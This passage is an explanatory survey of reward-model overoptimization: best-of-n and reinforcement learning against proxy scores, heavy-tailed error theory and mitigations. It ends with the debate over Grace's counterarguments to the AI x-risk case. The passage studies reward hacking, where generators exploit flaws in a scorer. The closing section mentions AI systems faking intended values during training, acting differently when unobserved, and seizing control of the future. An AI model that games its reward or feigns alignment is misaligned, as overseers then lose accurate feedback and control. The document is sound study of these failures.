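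They tried best-of-n and also reinforcement learning, which trains the generator itself to write responses that the proxy scores highly. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first describes the initial gain, and the second describes how quickly that gain shrinks and reverses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats, where it still predicted the gold score well.

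The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger ones gave higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The number of different comparisons mattered more than the amount of training, since four times as much data clearly helped but going through the same data four times did not.

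A larger generator started better and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar result, partly because a generator can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure of how much different methods optimize. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores.

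This rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Ordinary noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, selecting for a high proxy score raises both on average, in proportion to their variances. The gold score then rises less than the proxy score, but on average it never falls. This is why best-of-n did so little harm in the worked example with 10,000 irrelevant coordinates.

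Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better among ordinary responses, the proxy learns to reward length, and the search keeps selecting for length after extra words stop helping. Noise with more frequent extreme values could also produce a fall.

### How much optimization the data supports

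The 2022 experiment found no simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they argue that the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Each part comes from a fact about picking the largest of several random numbers. If we draw m numbers from a bell curve, the largest is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-n picks the largest of n such draws, and K is roughly log n, so the gain can grow only about as fast as √K. But we also have to recognize the best response. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so we can't use them to find the best of a larger set, which limits the gain to about √log M. The lower of the two limits applies.

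The KL divergence should therefore grow with log M. With less divergence, we waste some of the data, and with more, we optimize against a score that the data no longer supports. Aouad and colleagues' upper and lower bounds don't determine the exact rate, so ten times as many comparisons could justify between 1.2 and 2.3 more nats, or about three to ten times as many samples. The returns from more comparisons are small, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

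They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n with the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The pattern held when they randomly reversed a third of the labels, and also when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

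Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. For the larger proxies, the square root did better by a small but statistically significant margin when the labels had no noise. The evidence is much stronger for slow, logarithmic growth than for the square root. Gold scores for individual prompts also didn't exactly follow the bell curves that the theory assumes, and nobody has yet tested the rule with human preferences.

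In the formula the gain levels off, but in the 2022 experiment it turned into a loss, probably because the proxies differ. The proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons, so a response gets an average score if the comparisons contain no information about it. Optimizing against that proxy can't lower the expected quality. A trained network extrapolates to unfamiliar responses and can score them far too highly, like the image classifiers that gave high-confidence labels to images unlike any photograph.

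### What the winning answers look like

Gao and colleagues print the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling paragraph about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
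| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer won at n = 10, but a series of wrong ones beat it at larger n. The wrong answers are fluent sentences on roughly the right subject rather than static, as we would expect when every candidate comes from a language model, and a reader has to think about the riddle to see that they fail. The "gold" score also comes from a reward model and can be wrong. In the last row, it is higher for the pothole than for the sponge, although a pothole isn't full of holes. One riddle can't show the average trend.

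When answers are harder to check, the faults are more often stylistic. In lecture slides on training with human feedback, Lambert describes the typical result as verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

These scores can also miss repetition. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a gold judge on votes for Reddit stories, trained smaller judges on its labels, and used the smaller judges to train story generators. Training the generator applies more optimization than picking the best of n. In one setting, 94% of the stories opened with the same line at the point in training where the gold judge rated them highest. The judge compares two stories written for the same prompt, so it can't detect that stories for other prompts begin the same way. A frozen GAN discriminator can't detect this kind of repetition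 either.

The most accurate judge wasn't always the best one to optimize against. The gold judge gave higher ratings to a generator optimized against a judge that agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time than to one optimized against a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples was also a poor guide for image classifiers.

### A preference for familiar text

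Maximizing a classifier's confidence tends to favour rare examples, but human preference data may push the other way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare responses favour familiar text even when it is no better, since familiar text is easier to read and easier to believe. They model the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log p(response)

where p is the probability that a base model, trained only to predict ordinary text, gives to the response. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the raters found the more probable one more helpful. They did, and α came out at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

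If we train a generator on this reward with a penalty of strength β on KL divergence, the best possible result is

p_trained(response) ∝ p(response)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the base model tells one three times as often as the other. With γ = 2 the trained model tells it nine times as often, and with γ = 5, 243 times as often. A small bias can thus settle every tie in favour of the most familiar answer. *Verbalized Sampling* shows a chatbot that answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about getting mugged. Best-of-n with a reward model that has this bias should also pick the most familiar of several equally good candidates.

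The estimate of α probably includes some real quality, because one of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clearer writing may also be more probable. But a prompting experiment gives the theory some support. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses along with their probabilities, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 without any new training, so the trained models could evidently still produce less typical answers.

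Sameness can also have causes other than familiarity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that attributes it to preference training and finds that the earlier step, imitating good responses, preserves variety. It also cites a study that traced one cliché, a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in a model's later training data. The generator had learned that cliché from examples, so a biased reward model needn't have been involved.

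### Scoring every possible one-token answer

The results of all these experiments depend on both what the reward model scores highly and what the generator tends to produce. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, removed the generator. They had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that a language model processes as one unit, and these models' vocabularies contain between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. Because the search covers every one-token answer, it is certain to find the one each model scores highest.

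The top answers were mostly sensible. One reward model, built on Google's Gemma, scored variations of "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest. Another, from the same developer but built on Meta's Llama, put "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based one gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also placed ordinary words for minority groups, such as gay people, near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear too often in the responses that raters rejected.

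"Love" is a typical answer to the question and arguably a good one. "Sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, is arguably a good answer too, but few people would think of it. The Gemma-based model still ranked it close to "love". "Sonder" also scored highly as an answer to what the worst thing ever is, so its score can't just reflect how well it fits the question.

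Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For "the best thing ever", this was true of all ten reward models, but of only two after Christian and colleagues allowed for positive words being more common. For "the worst thing ever", it was true of eight even after that correction. The researchers suggest that the bias comes from the base models, which were originally trained to predict common text.

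In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such an influence. Llama-based reward models rank words about freedom and success higher than Gemma-based ones do, while Gemma-based ones rank words about love and friendship higher. The difference appeared even with identical preference data and training, and the original language models' word probabilities differ in the same way. What counts as familiar therefore depends on both the base model and the people who made the comparisons.

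Longer answers gave the search more options. On the original question, the Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" at about 4.6. A gradient-guided search over three-token answers found "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it, which scored 9.4. If the scores are read as Bradley–Terry log-odds, that gap implies that about 99% of people would prefer the second answer. When the researchers dropped the request for one word and searched for longer answers, one winner ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A language model would hardly ever write that, so best-of-n would hardly ever find it. The reward model has the same errors under both methods, but best-of-n misses many of them because its candidates come from a language model.

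To compare the scores with human judgement, Christian and colleagues used a website where 12,515 people had ranked thousands of things, people and concepts by choosing between pairs. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the reward models was 320. Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with each other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The website's users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not. Still, if reward models share errors that people don't make, some of a proxy's mistakes won't show up in a gold model's scores, and gold-model experiments will make optimization look safer than it is.

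## Best-of-n sampling on questions with checkable answers

When a mathematics problem has a known answer or a programming task has a set of tests, researchers can check answers without relying on another reward model. They use such questions to find out when selecting answers by reward model score does harm. Reward models are needed only when some answers can't be checked, but the results may help us understand those cases too.

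If a language model solves a problem 30% of the time, ten samples include at least one right answer 97% of the time, and the hard part is picking it out.

### Accuracy at each rank

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from an identity about ranks. As in the derivation of the KL formula, let u be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. Let Q(u) be the probability that an answer at rank u is right. Then

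accuracy of best-of-n = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

The expected accuracy of best-of-n is a weighted average of accuracy across the reward model's ranking of answers, with more weight on the top of the ranking as n grows. At n = 64, answers above the 99th percentile get 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%, of the weight. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect accuracy.

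A made-up example shows how much a small fault among the top-scoring answers can matter. Suppose Q(u) rises steadily from 0 for the lowest-scoring answers to 60% for the highest, so that 30% of all answers are right. A faulty reward model is identical to this one except that every answer in its top 1% is wrong.

| n | Accuracy with the sound reward model | Accuracy with the faulty one |
|---|---|---|
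| 1 | 30.0% | 29.4% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 48.8% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 30.7% |
| 256 | 59.8% | 4.5% |

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. The sound and faulty models perform almost equally well on this test. The sound model scores a random right answer above a random wrong one 73.8% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the faulty model.

Gui and colleagues also calculate how one more sample affects accuracy. The new sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner, so its effect depends on how Q changes between the old winner's rank and the new one's. After n samples, the ranks that matter most are those near n/(n + 1), which for n = 64 is about the 98.5th percentile. As n grows, accuracy never falls if Q rises all the way to the top rank, but it eventually falls if Q turns down near the top. The accuracy curve never changes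 direction more times than Q does.

Gui and colleagues credit earlier work for the rank form of best-of-n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used it to argue that as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong. Suppose the right answers are those with scores between the 40th and 60th percentiles and those between the 99.9th and 99.99th. Accuracy then falls from 20% at n = 1 to about 3% at n = 30, climbs to 54% at n = 1,000, and falls again. Gui and colleagues' weaker result allows for this, and they point out that a mixture of easy and hard questions could produce several reversals.

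### What a very high score is evidence of

Whether Q turns down at the top depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an error, with quality 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose the error is independent of quality. A score of s then has two possible explanations. Either the answer is right and the error is s − 1, or it is wrong and the error is s. By Bayes' rule,

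odds that the answer is right = (0.3 / 0.7) × p(error = s − 1) / p(error = s)

So it all comes down to how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1.

For Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the last ratio is exp(s − ½), which grows without limit, so an answer with an extremely high score is almost certainly right. The density of Laplace errors falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. With scale 1, the ratio is e for every s above 1, so the odds stop rising at 1.16 and accuracy levels off at about 54%. The density of heavy-tailed errors falls off more slowly than any exponential. When s is very large, an error of s is almost as likely as an error of s − 1, so the score gives no useful information about whether the answer is right, and accuracy returns to 30%.

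The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is right. The heavy-tailed column uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In the last column the errors are Gaussian again, but their standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones.

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Heavy-tailed | Gaussian, wider for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 54% | 57% | 49% |
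| 3 | 84% | 54% | 56% | 39% |
| 5 | 97% | 54% | 48% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 54% | 39% | Almost 0 |
| Limit | 100% | 54% | 30% | 0 |

The last column has the worst results, although its distributions have no heavy tails. The logarithm of a Gaussian density falls with the squared distance from the mean, divided by twice the variance. In the log ratio of the two densities, the right answers' higher mean score (by 1) adds a term that grows only in proportion to s, while the difference in variance adds one that grows with s². At a high enough score, the wider distribution therefore has the higher density.

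In the Gaussian column, a score above 5 occurs about once in 100,000 answers, so the gains come slowly. In the heavy-tailed column, a score above 10 occurs about once in 850, so a search reaches the damaging region much sooner. For heavy-tailed errors and answers that are right half the time, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and about 23 with five. Larger errors lower the peak but barely change the n at which it occurs.

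Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already proved, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a version of the contrast between light and heavy tails. They considered the average quality of responses whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average returns to what it was without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

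They also showed that a penalty on KL divergence doesn't reliably prevent the failure. Suppose we train a generator to produce responses scoring above t with probability 1/t, which adds about 1 to its average score. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is then roughly 1/t times the log of the factor by which those responses became more likely. If their original probability was 1/t³, the divergence is about (2 log t)/t, which approaches zero as t grows. A generator can therefore get a high average score from a few vastly overrated responses while staying very close to its original distribution.

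Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and the last column above shows what can happen when errors depend on quality.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found signs of unequal spread in real scores. They used 10,000 answers to each problem, for 2,878 combinations of a mathematics or programming problem and a generator, and scored them with six reward models. Right answers had higher scores on average, but wrong ones often had the larger variance. For Gaussian scores, they estimate that wrong answers catch up with right ones at around

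n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

In the example above, that is e², or about 7 samples. I think unequal spread is a more likely cause of real failures than heavy tails, because researchers have seen unequal spread in the scores of several reward models.

### Pools of 256 answers to mathematics problems

Gui and colleagues tested real reward models on MATH-500, a set of 500 fairly hard mathematics problems, and on the GSM8K test set, which has 1,319 school-level problems. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each problem. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Because the answers were the same both times, any difference in accuracy had to come from the scoring.

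When the reward models were given the questions, none of the eight accuracy curves had a statistically supported downturn up to n = 256. Without the questions, one curve had a clear downturn, that of the reward model Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The problem also appeared in Q, as the rank identity requires. The 1% of answers that the model scored highest were 3.1 points less accurate than average, compared with 5.4 points more accurate when it was given the questions.

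Two controls count against the obvious explanation that an answer can't be judged without the question. In one, the question was replaced with the text "[Question omitted]", and in the other with a question from a different problem. Neither produced a supported downturn. The original test had also presented the answer as if the user had written it, and Gui and colleagues consider this change of format an important alternative explanation. Another of the reward models, Skywork's 4-billion-parameter one, ranked MATH-500 answers almost as well without the questions (79.9% of pairs correct) as with them (81.2%), probably because a worked solution reveals most of the problem.

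Tulu's highest-scoring answers in the failed test were shorter than the others, contained fewer equations, and were less likely to mark a final answer.

### Failures in code

Gui and colleagues then used a public collection with 32 responses to each prompt from four language models. It covers five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, short Python programs and following instructions. Pairing each task with each of 13 reward models gave 65 combinations.

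In six of the 65 cases, all on the programming task, the top eighth of responses were less accurate than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2, then fell 5.9 points by n = 32. With several others, accuracy fell from the start. Compared with picking a program at random, picking the best of 32 lowered accuracy by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B.

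The highest-scoring wrong programs were typically about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to describe it in a comment at the top, but less likely to include examples or checks. In this report's terms they are exploits, because they have features that usually distinguish good code but don't do what the prompt asked. Gui and colleagues caution that these are correlations, so they don't show which feature raised the score.

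Whether a reward model is safe to optimize against also depends on which model wrote the answers. The eighth of Llama-3-8B's programs that Eurus scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average, but the top eighth of Claude 3 Haiku's programs were 12.7 points less accurate than average.

These results weaken the practical case against judging reward models by average ranking accuracy. In principle, a reward model can rank well overall and fail among the answers it scores highest. Gui and colleagues produced this in a simulation where the reward model's errors were wider on wrong answers. The accuracy of the selected answers fell even though the simulated model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. But the real reward models that failed also ranked badly overall, getting between 38.7% and 53.7% of pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. Overall ranking accuracy was also almost as good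 as accuracy in the top eighth at predicting where a limit on n would help. The two measures scored 0.972 and 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the difference was within the margin of error.

### What a pool cannot show

The 59 combinations without a bad top eighth do not show that best-of-n is safe with those reward models. It could still fail when n is larger than the pool tested, for example at n = 33 for a pool of 32 answers or n = 1,000 for a pool of 256.

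Suppose a reward model goes wrong only in the top 0.01% of its ranking. At n = 256, the selected answer comes from that region 2.5% of the time, so the fault can lower accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. At n = 10,000, the selected answer comes from there 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that for any accuracy curve measured up to some n, there is another that matches it as closely as we like up to that n but later returns to the accuracy of a random answer.

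In one of their simulations, the errors followed Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost Gaussian. Accuracy kept rising up to n = 512, the largest value tested, but it must eventually fall back to its starting level because the distribution is heavy-tailed.

Yano and colleagues report that accuracy gains slowed or accuracy fell in several settings, and that it fell particularly often with one reward model. Their pools of 10,000 answers can reveal faults that wouldn't show up in a pool of 32. But the researchers also used other reward models and some much weaker generators, so we can't attribute the difference to pool size alone.

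### Limiting n and softening the choice

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts in the public collection to find reward models with a bad top eighth. They chose the best n for each of these, left n at 32 for the others, and measured the effect on the other half of the prompts. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points over the six with a bad top eighth. This method needs answers that have already been checked, from the same generator and the same kind of task.

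Yano and colleagues estimate a limit on n without checked answers. Their program fits two bell curves to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers. If the other curve is wider, the program stops once it reaches the n given by the formula above, but never before 32 samples. This improved accuracy on the problems where ordinary best-of-n declined, and saved computation. It can't help when wrong answers score higher on average, as they did with several of the reward models on the programming task, because the program would then treat the wrong answers as right.

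Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on a reward model altered so that its top 5% of scores were inversely related to true quality. From about n = 50, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than taking the top answer. In the public collection, Gui and colleagues found that a version based on ranks gained 0.68 points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 across the six bad ones, almost the same as limiting n. Choosing λ also required checked answers in both studies.

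Softening can be less effective elsewhere. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit of softening modest.

Another option is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Gui and colleagues cite work in which ensembles reduced over-optimization in some settings, and another paper whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. We would expect ensembles to help only partly, because the fooling images still reached high confidence against the average of three networks.

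### The pessimistic rule

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) attribute the danger to how much best-of-n can magnify the reward model's rare errors. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. Since best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, the loss from those errors can grow like √(n × ε²). If ε² is 0.0001, this bound is 0.01 at n = 1 but 1 at n = 10,000, which is the full difference in score between a right and a wrong answer. The loss from failing to draw a good answer at all shrinks as n grows, so a moderate n is best.

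Their alternative gives each answer the weight

max(0, score − c) / β

The program sets the cut-off c so that the weights average 1 over the n samples. It then goes through the samples, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and stops at the first one it accepts. An answer that scores below the cut-off is never accepted. Above the cut-off, an answer's chance grows linearly with its score rather than exponentially. If scores run from 0 to R, no answer becomes more than roughly R/β times as likely as it was originally, however many samples the program draws. Huang and colleagues call the rule pessimistic because it limits how far a high score can raise an answer's chance. They prove that for a fixed β, the guaranteed accuracy doesn't fall as n grows.

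They compared the rule with the best of 8,192 samples. The table shows results on GSM8K for answers written by Mistral-7B, with the reward models in order of size. The figures are percentage changes from the accuracy of a single answer, so an increase from 40% to 50% would count as 25%.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-based | +22.5% | +25.4% |
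| Llama-based | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the best β for each case, the rule prevented a loss with the smallest reward model, made little difference with the middle two, and reduced the gain with the largest. Huang and colleagues also found that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n did about as well as their rule. The rule's main advantage is therefore that a large n is safer to use, although someone still has to choose β.

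### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The pessimistic rule treats equally high-scoring answers alike, whether or not they resemble anything the reward model has seen. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unfamiliar answers instead. They train a small network to predict the activity in one of the reward model's layers, using ordinary answers from the generator. The predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of answer and poor for strange ones, so the prediction error measures strangeness. The adjusted score is

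score − λ × prediction error

and the program picks the answer for which this is highest.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator and OASST as the reward model. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, were new to it. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
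|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalized score at n = 512 gave higher accuracy than the reward model alone at the reward model's best n, which the pessimistic rule seldom did. The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with n, but its own figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

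On the two harder tests, the penalty worked best without the reward model. Used alone, it selects the answer most like the generator's ordinary output, so the most typical answer was right more often than the one the reward model scored highest. The penalty plays the same role as the log-prior term in activation maximization.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a set format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues suggest that the wrong answer looked unfamiliar because it didn't follow the format. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

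Plain best-of-n also did worst with the OASST reward model in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, so OASST leaves the most room for improvement. With a reward model as good as ArmoRM, an unusual answer with a high score would more often be right, so penalizing unfamiliar answers might reduce accuracy, as the pessimistic rule did.

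## The dispute over generated faces and learned values

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what would happen if an AI searched over plans for changing the world, using a learned model of what people value as the classifier. Nobody has yet run such a search at full scale, and both sides have cited computer-generated faces as evidence. They disagree about what the AI would learn, whether it would sample plans or maximize a score, how hard it would search, and whether people could judge the results.

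### Noses and boredom

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for gaps in a three-step argument that AI threatens human existence. The steps are that AI systems more capable than people will probably pursue goals, that most such goals would lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe, and that these systems could take control of the future.

The generated faces are relevant to the second step. One reason people give for that step is that value is "fragile", meaning that an AI whose values were similar to ours would still create a future worth almost nothing to us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this by imagining AIs that lacked one part of our values. For example, an AI that had learned everything we care about except our dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

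Grace replies that this only shows what happens when a part is missing. Faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong, yet programs trained on photographs of faces don't leave out noses. She shows eight faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, without picking the best, though she recalls once seeing a face of neon green goo there. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a network trained on many examples should make smaller mistakes.

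She also argues that small mistakes may be harmless. People's values would probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Acceptable values therefore span a range, and an AI with values in that range would be no worse for us, on average, than a future shaped by someone else. She thinks an AI's values could fall outside the range either because it had too few examples or because it only pretended during training to have the intended values. She grants that an AI that pretended could have values arbitrarily far from the intended ones, and her argument assumes that developers avoid this.

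### How close the learned values must be

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that some small errors are harmless. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and let U′(s) be the learned estimate, which is never wrong by more than ε. If s* is the best outcome and s′ is the one the AI's estimate ranks highest, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

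So the AI loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. If values run from 0 to 100 and every estimate is off by at most one point, the outcome it finds is at most two points worse than the best.

They worry about estimates that are nearly perfect in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few. Suppose an estimate is right except for one outcome in a million, which is worthless but gets the highest score, 101. The average error is only about 0.0001 points, yet an AI that maximizes this estimate gets nothing of value. We can't tell from the average error, which training usually reduces, whether an estimate has this problem.

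Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez, who discussed Grace's essay in a recorded conversation, disagreed about whether a single number can describe the distance between two sets of values. Fernandez proposed one:

distance = U(best outcome according to U) − U(best outcome according to U′)

This distance is how much you would lose, by your own standards, if someone else arranged the whole universe to suit themselves. Both men expected it to be large even between themselves. The formula assumes unlimited power to optimize, so a large distance need not contradict Grace's claim that human values are close enough together. People with quite different values live together without disaster, partly because none of them can rearrange everything. Whether two sets of values are "close" therefore depends on how powerful the optimization is.

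### Understanding values and acting on them

Some of Grace's critics expect a very capable AI to understand human values as well as it understands chemistry. They say the difficulty is getting it to act on those values, so she has answered the wrong question. Her defenders point out that Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communication, because no set of training examples could fully convey the boundary of a category like "good". If networks learn such boundaries better than he expected, that part of the problem is easier than it looked.

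The two positions are compatible if timing matters. Developers would need a good model of human values while they can still shape the AI's goals, so progress in learning from examples would help only if it came by then. A model that the AI acquires later, for its own purposes, would not help them.

Generated faces are good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept from examples. They can't show whether an AI would adopt a learned concept as its goal, because a face generator doesn't choose actions to achieve a goal. Experiments on that question have to compare what a model can report about people's wishes with what it does, especially when it has evidence that nobody is checking.

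### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, replied to Grace in a tweet: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that an AI can work out what a face is, but if we ask it for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face.

Yudkowsky had made a similar objection years before to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who proposed training machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence that valued smiles would fill space with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that these would not fool a recognizer more accurate than people are. His answer assumes that a recognizer accurate on ordinary cases will also be accurate on whatever a search produces. The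 classifiers in the fooling-image experiments were accurate on ordinary images and were still fooled.

Several people objected that Soares had misdescribed face generators. The website Grace used runs a GAN, and nobody uses it to find the highest-scoring image. One participant in the online discussion took "most face-like" to mean the image at the most probable point in the generator's input space. At that point all the input numbers are zero, and a well-known face generator produces an ordinary face there.

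Soares's defenders replied that an AI with a goal has to find outcomes that score well, which is different from finding probable ones. Someone who wants a very good essay doesn't want the most probable essay, which might be a single word. The most probable item may not be typical either. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 60. Sampling, maximizing probability and maximizing a classifier's score are three different procedures, and the generated faces are direct evidence only about sampling.

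Training a GAN involves optimizing against a classifier, the discriminator, that keeps learning. A frozen discriminator rewards very different output. One commenter compared this to a common kind of reinforcement learning, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. If people stop supplying labels, the critic stops improving, and the actor can begin to find actions that the critic scores too highly.

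Erdil accepted that engineers avoid maximizing a frozen face classifier, but said they do so because the method fails. To him, the example shows the danger of connecting a powerful search to a model that is reliable only on familiar inputs. Grace's side answered that if engineers can avoid the bad procedure for faces, they can avoid it for plans.

### Planners that sample

Jacob Cannell, who defended Grace's analogy at length, described how they might avoid it. A planner could work like a guided diffusion model, by combining a generative model of how events unfold with a classifier that recognizes good results:

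p(plan | good result) ∝ p(plan) × p(good result | plan)

The prior, p(plan), makes incoherent plans unlikely, so such a planner would not produce the equivalent of a grotesque face. Cannell thought a more likely failure was the equivalent of a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse when someone asked for a happy person. That would happen if the generator became much better than the classifier, so he proposed improving both together and testing the planner in simulation before using it.

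This argument is better than the original analogy because it describes a system that could act on goals. In this argument, the remaining risk comes from the classifier, as it did in the experiments with realistic but misclassified digits. The argument also depends on how heavily the planner weights the classifier. Someone in the same discussion noted that increasing this weight in diffusion planners produces higher-scoring but less realistic plans, much as strong guidance pushes images past the edge of their category.

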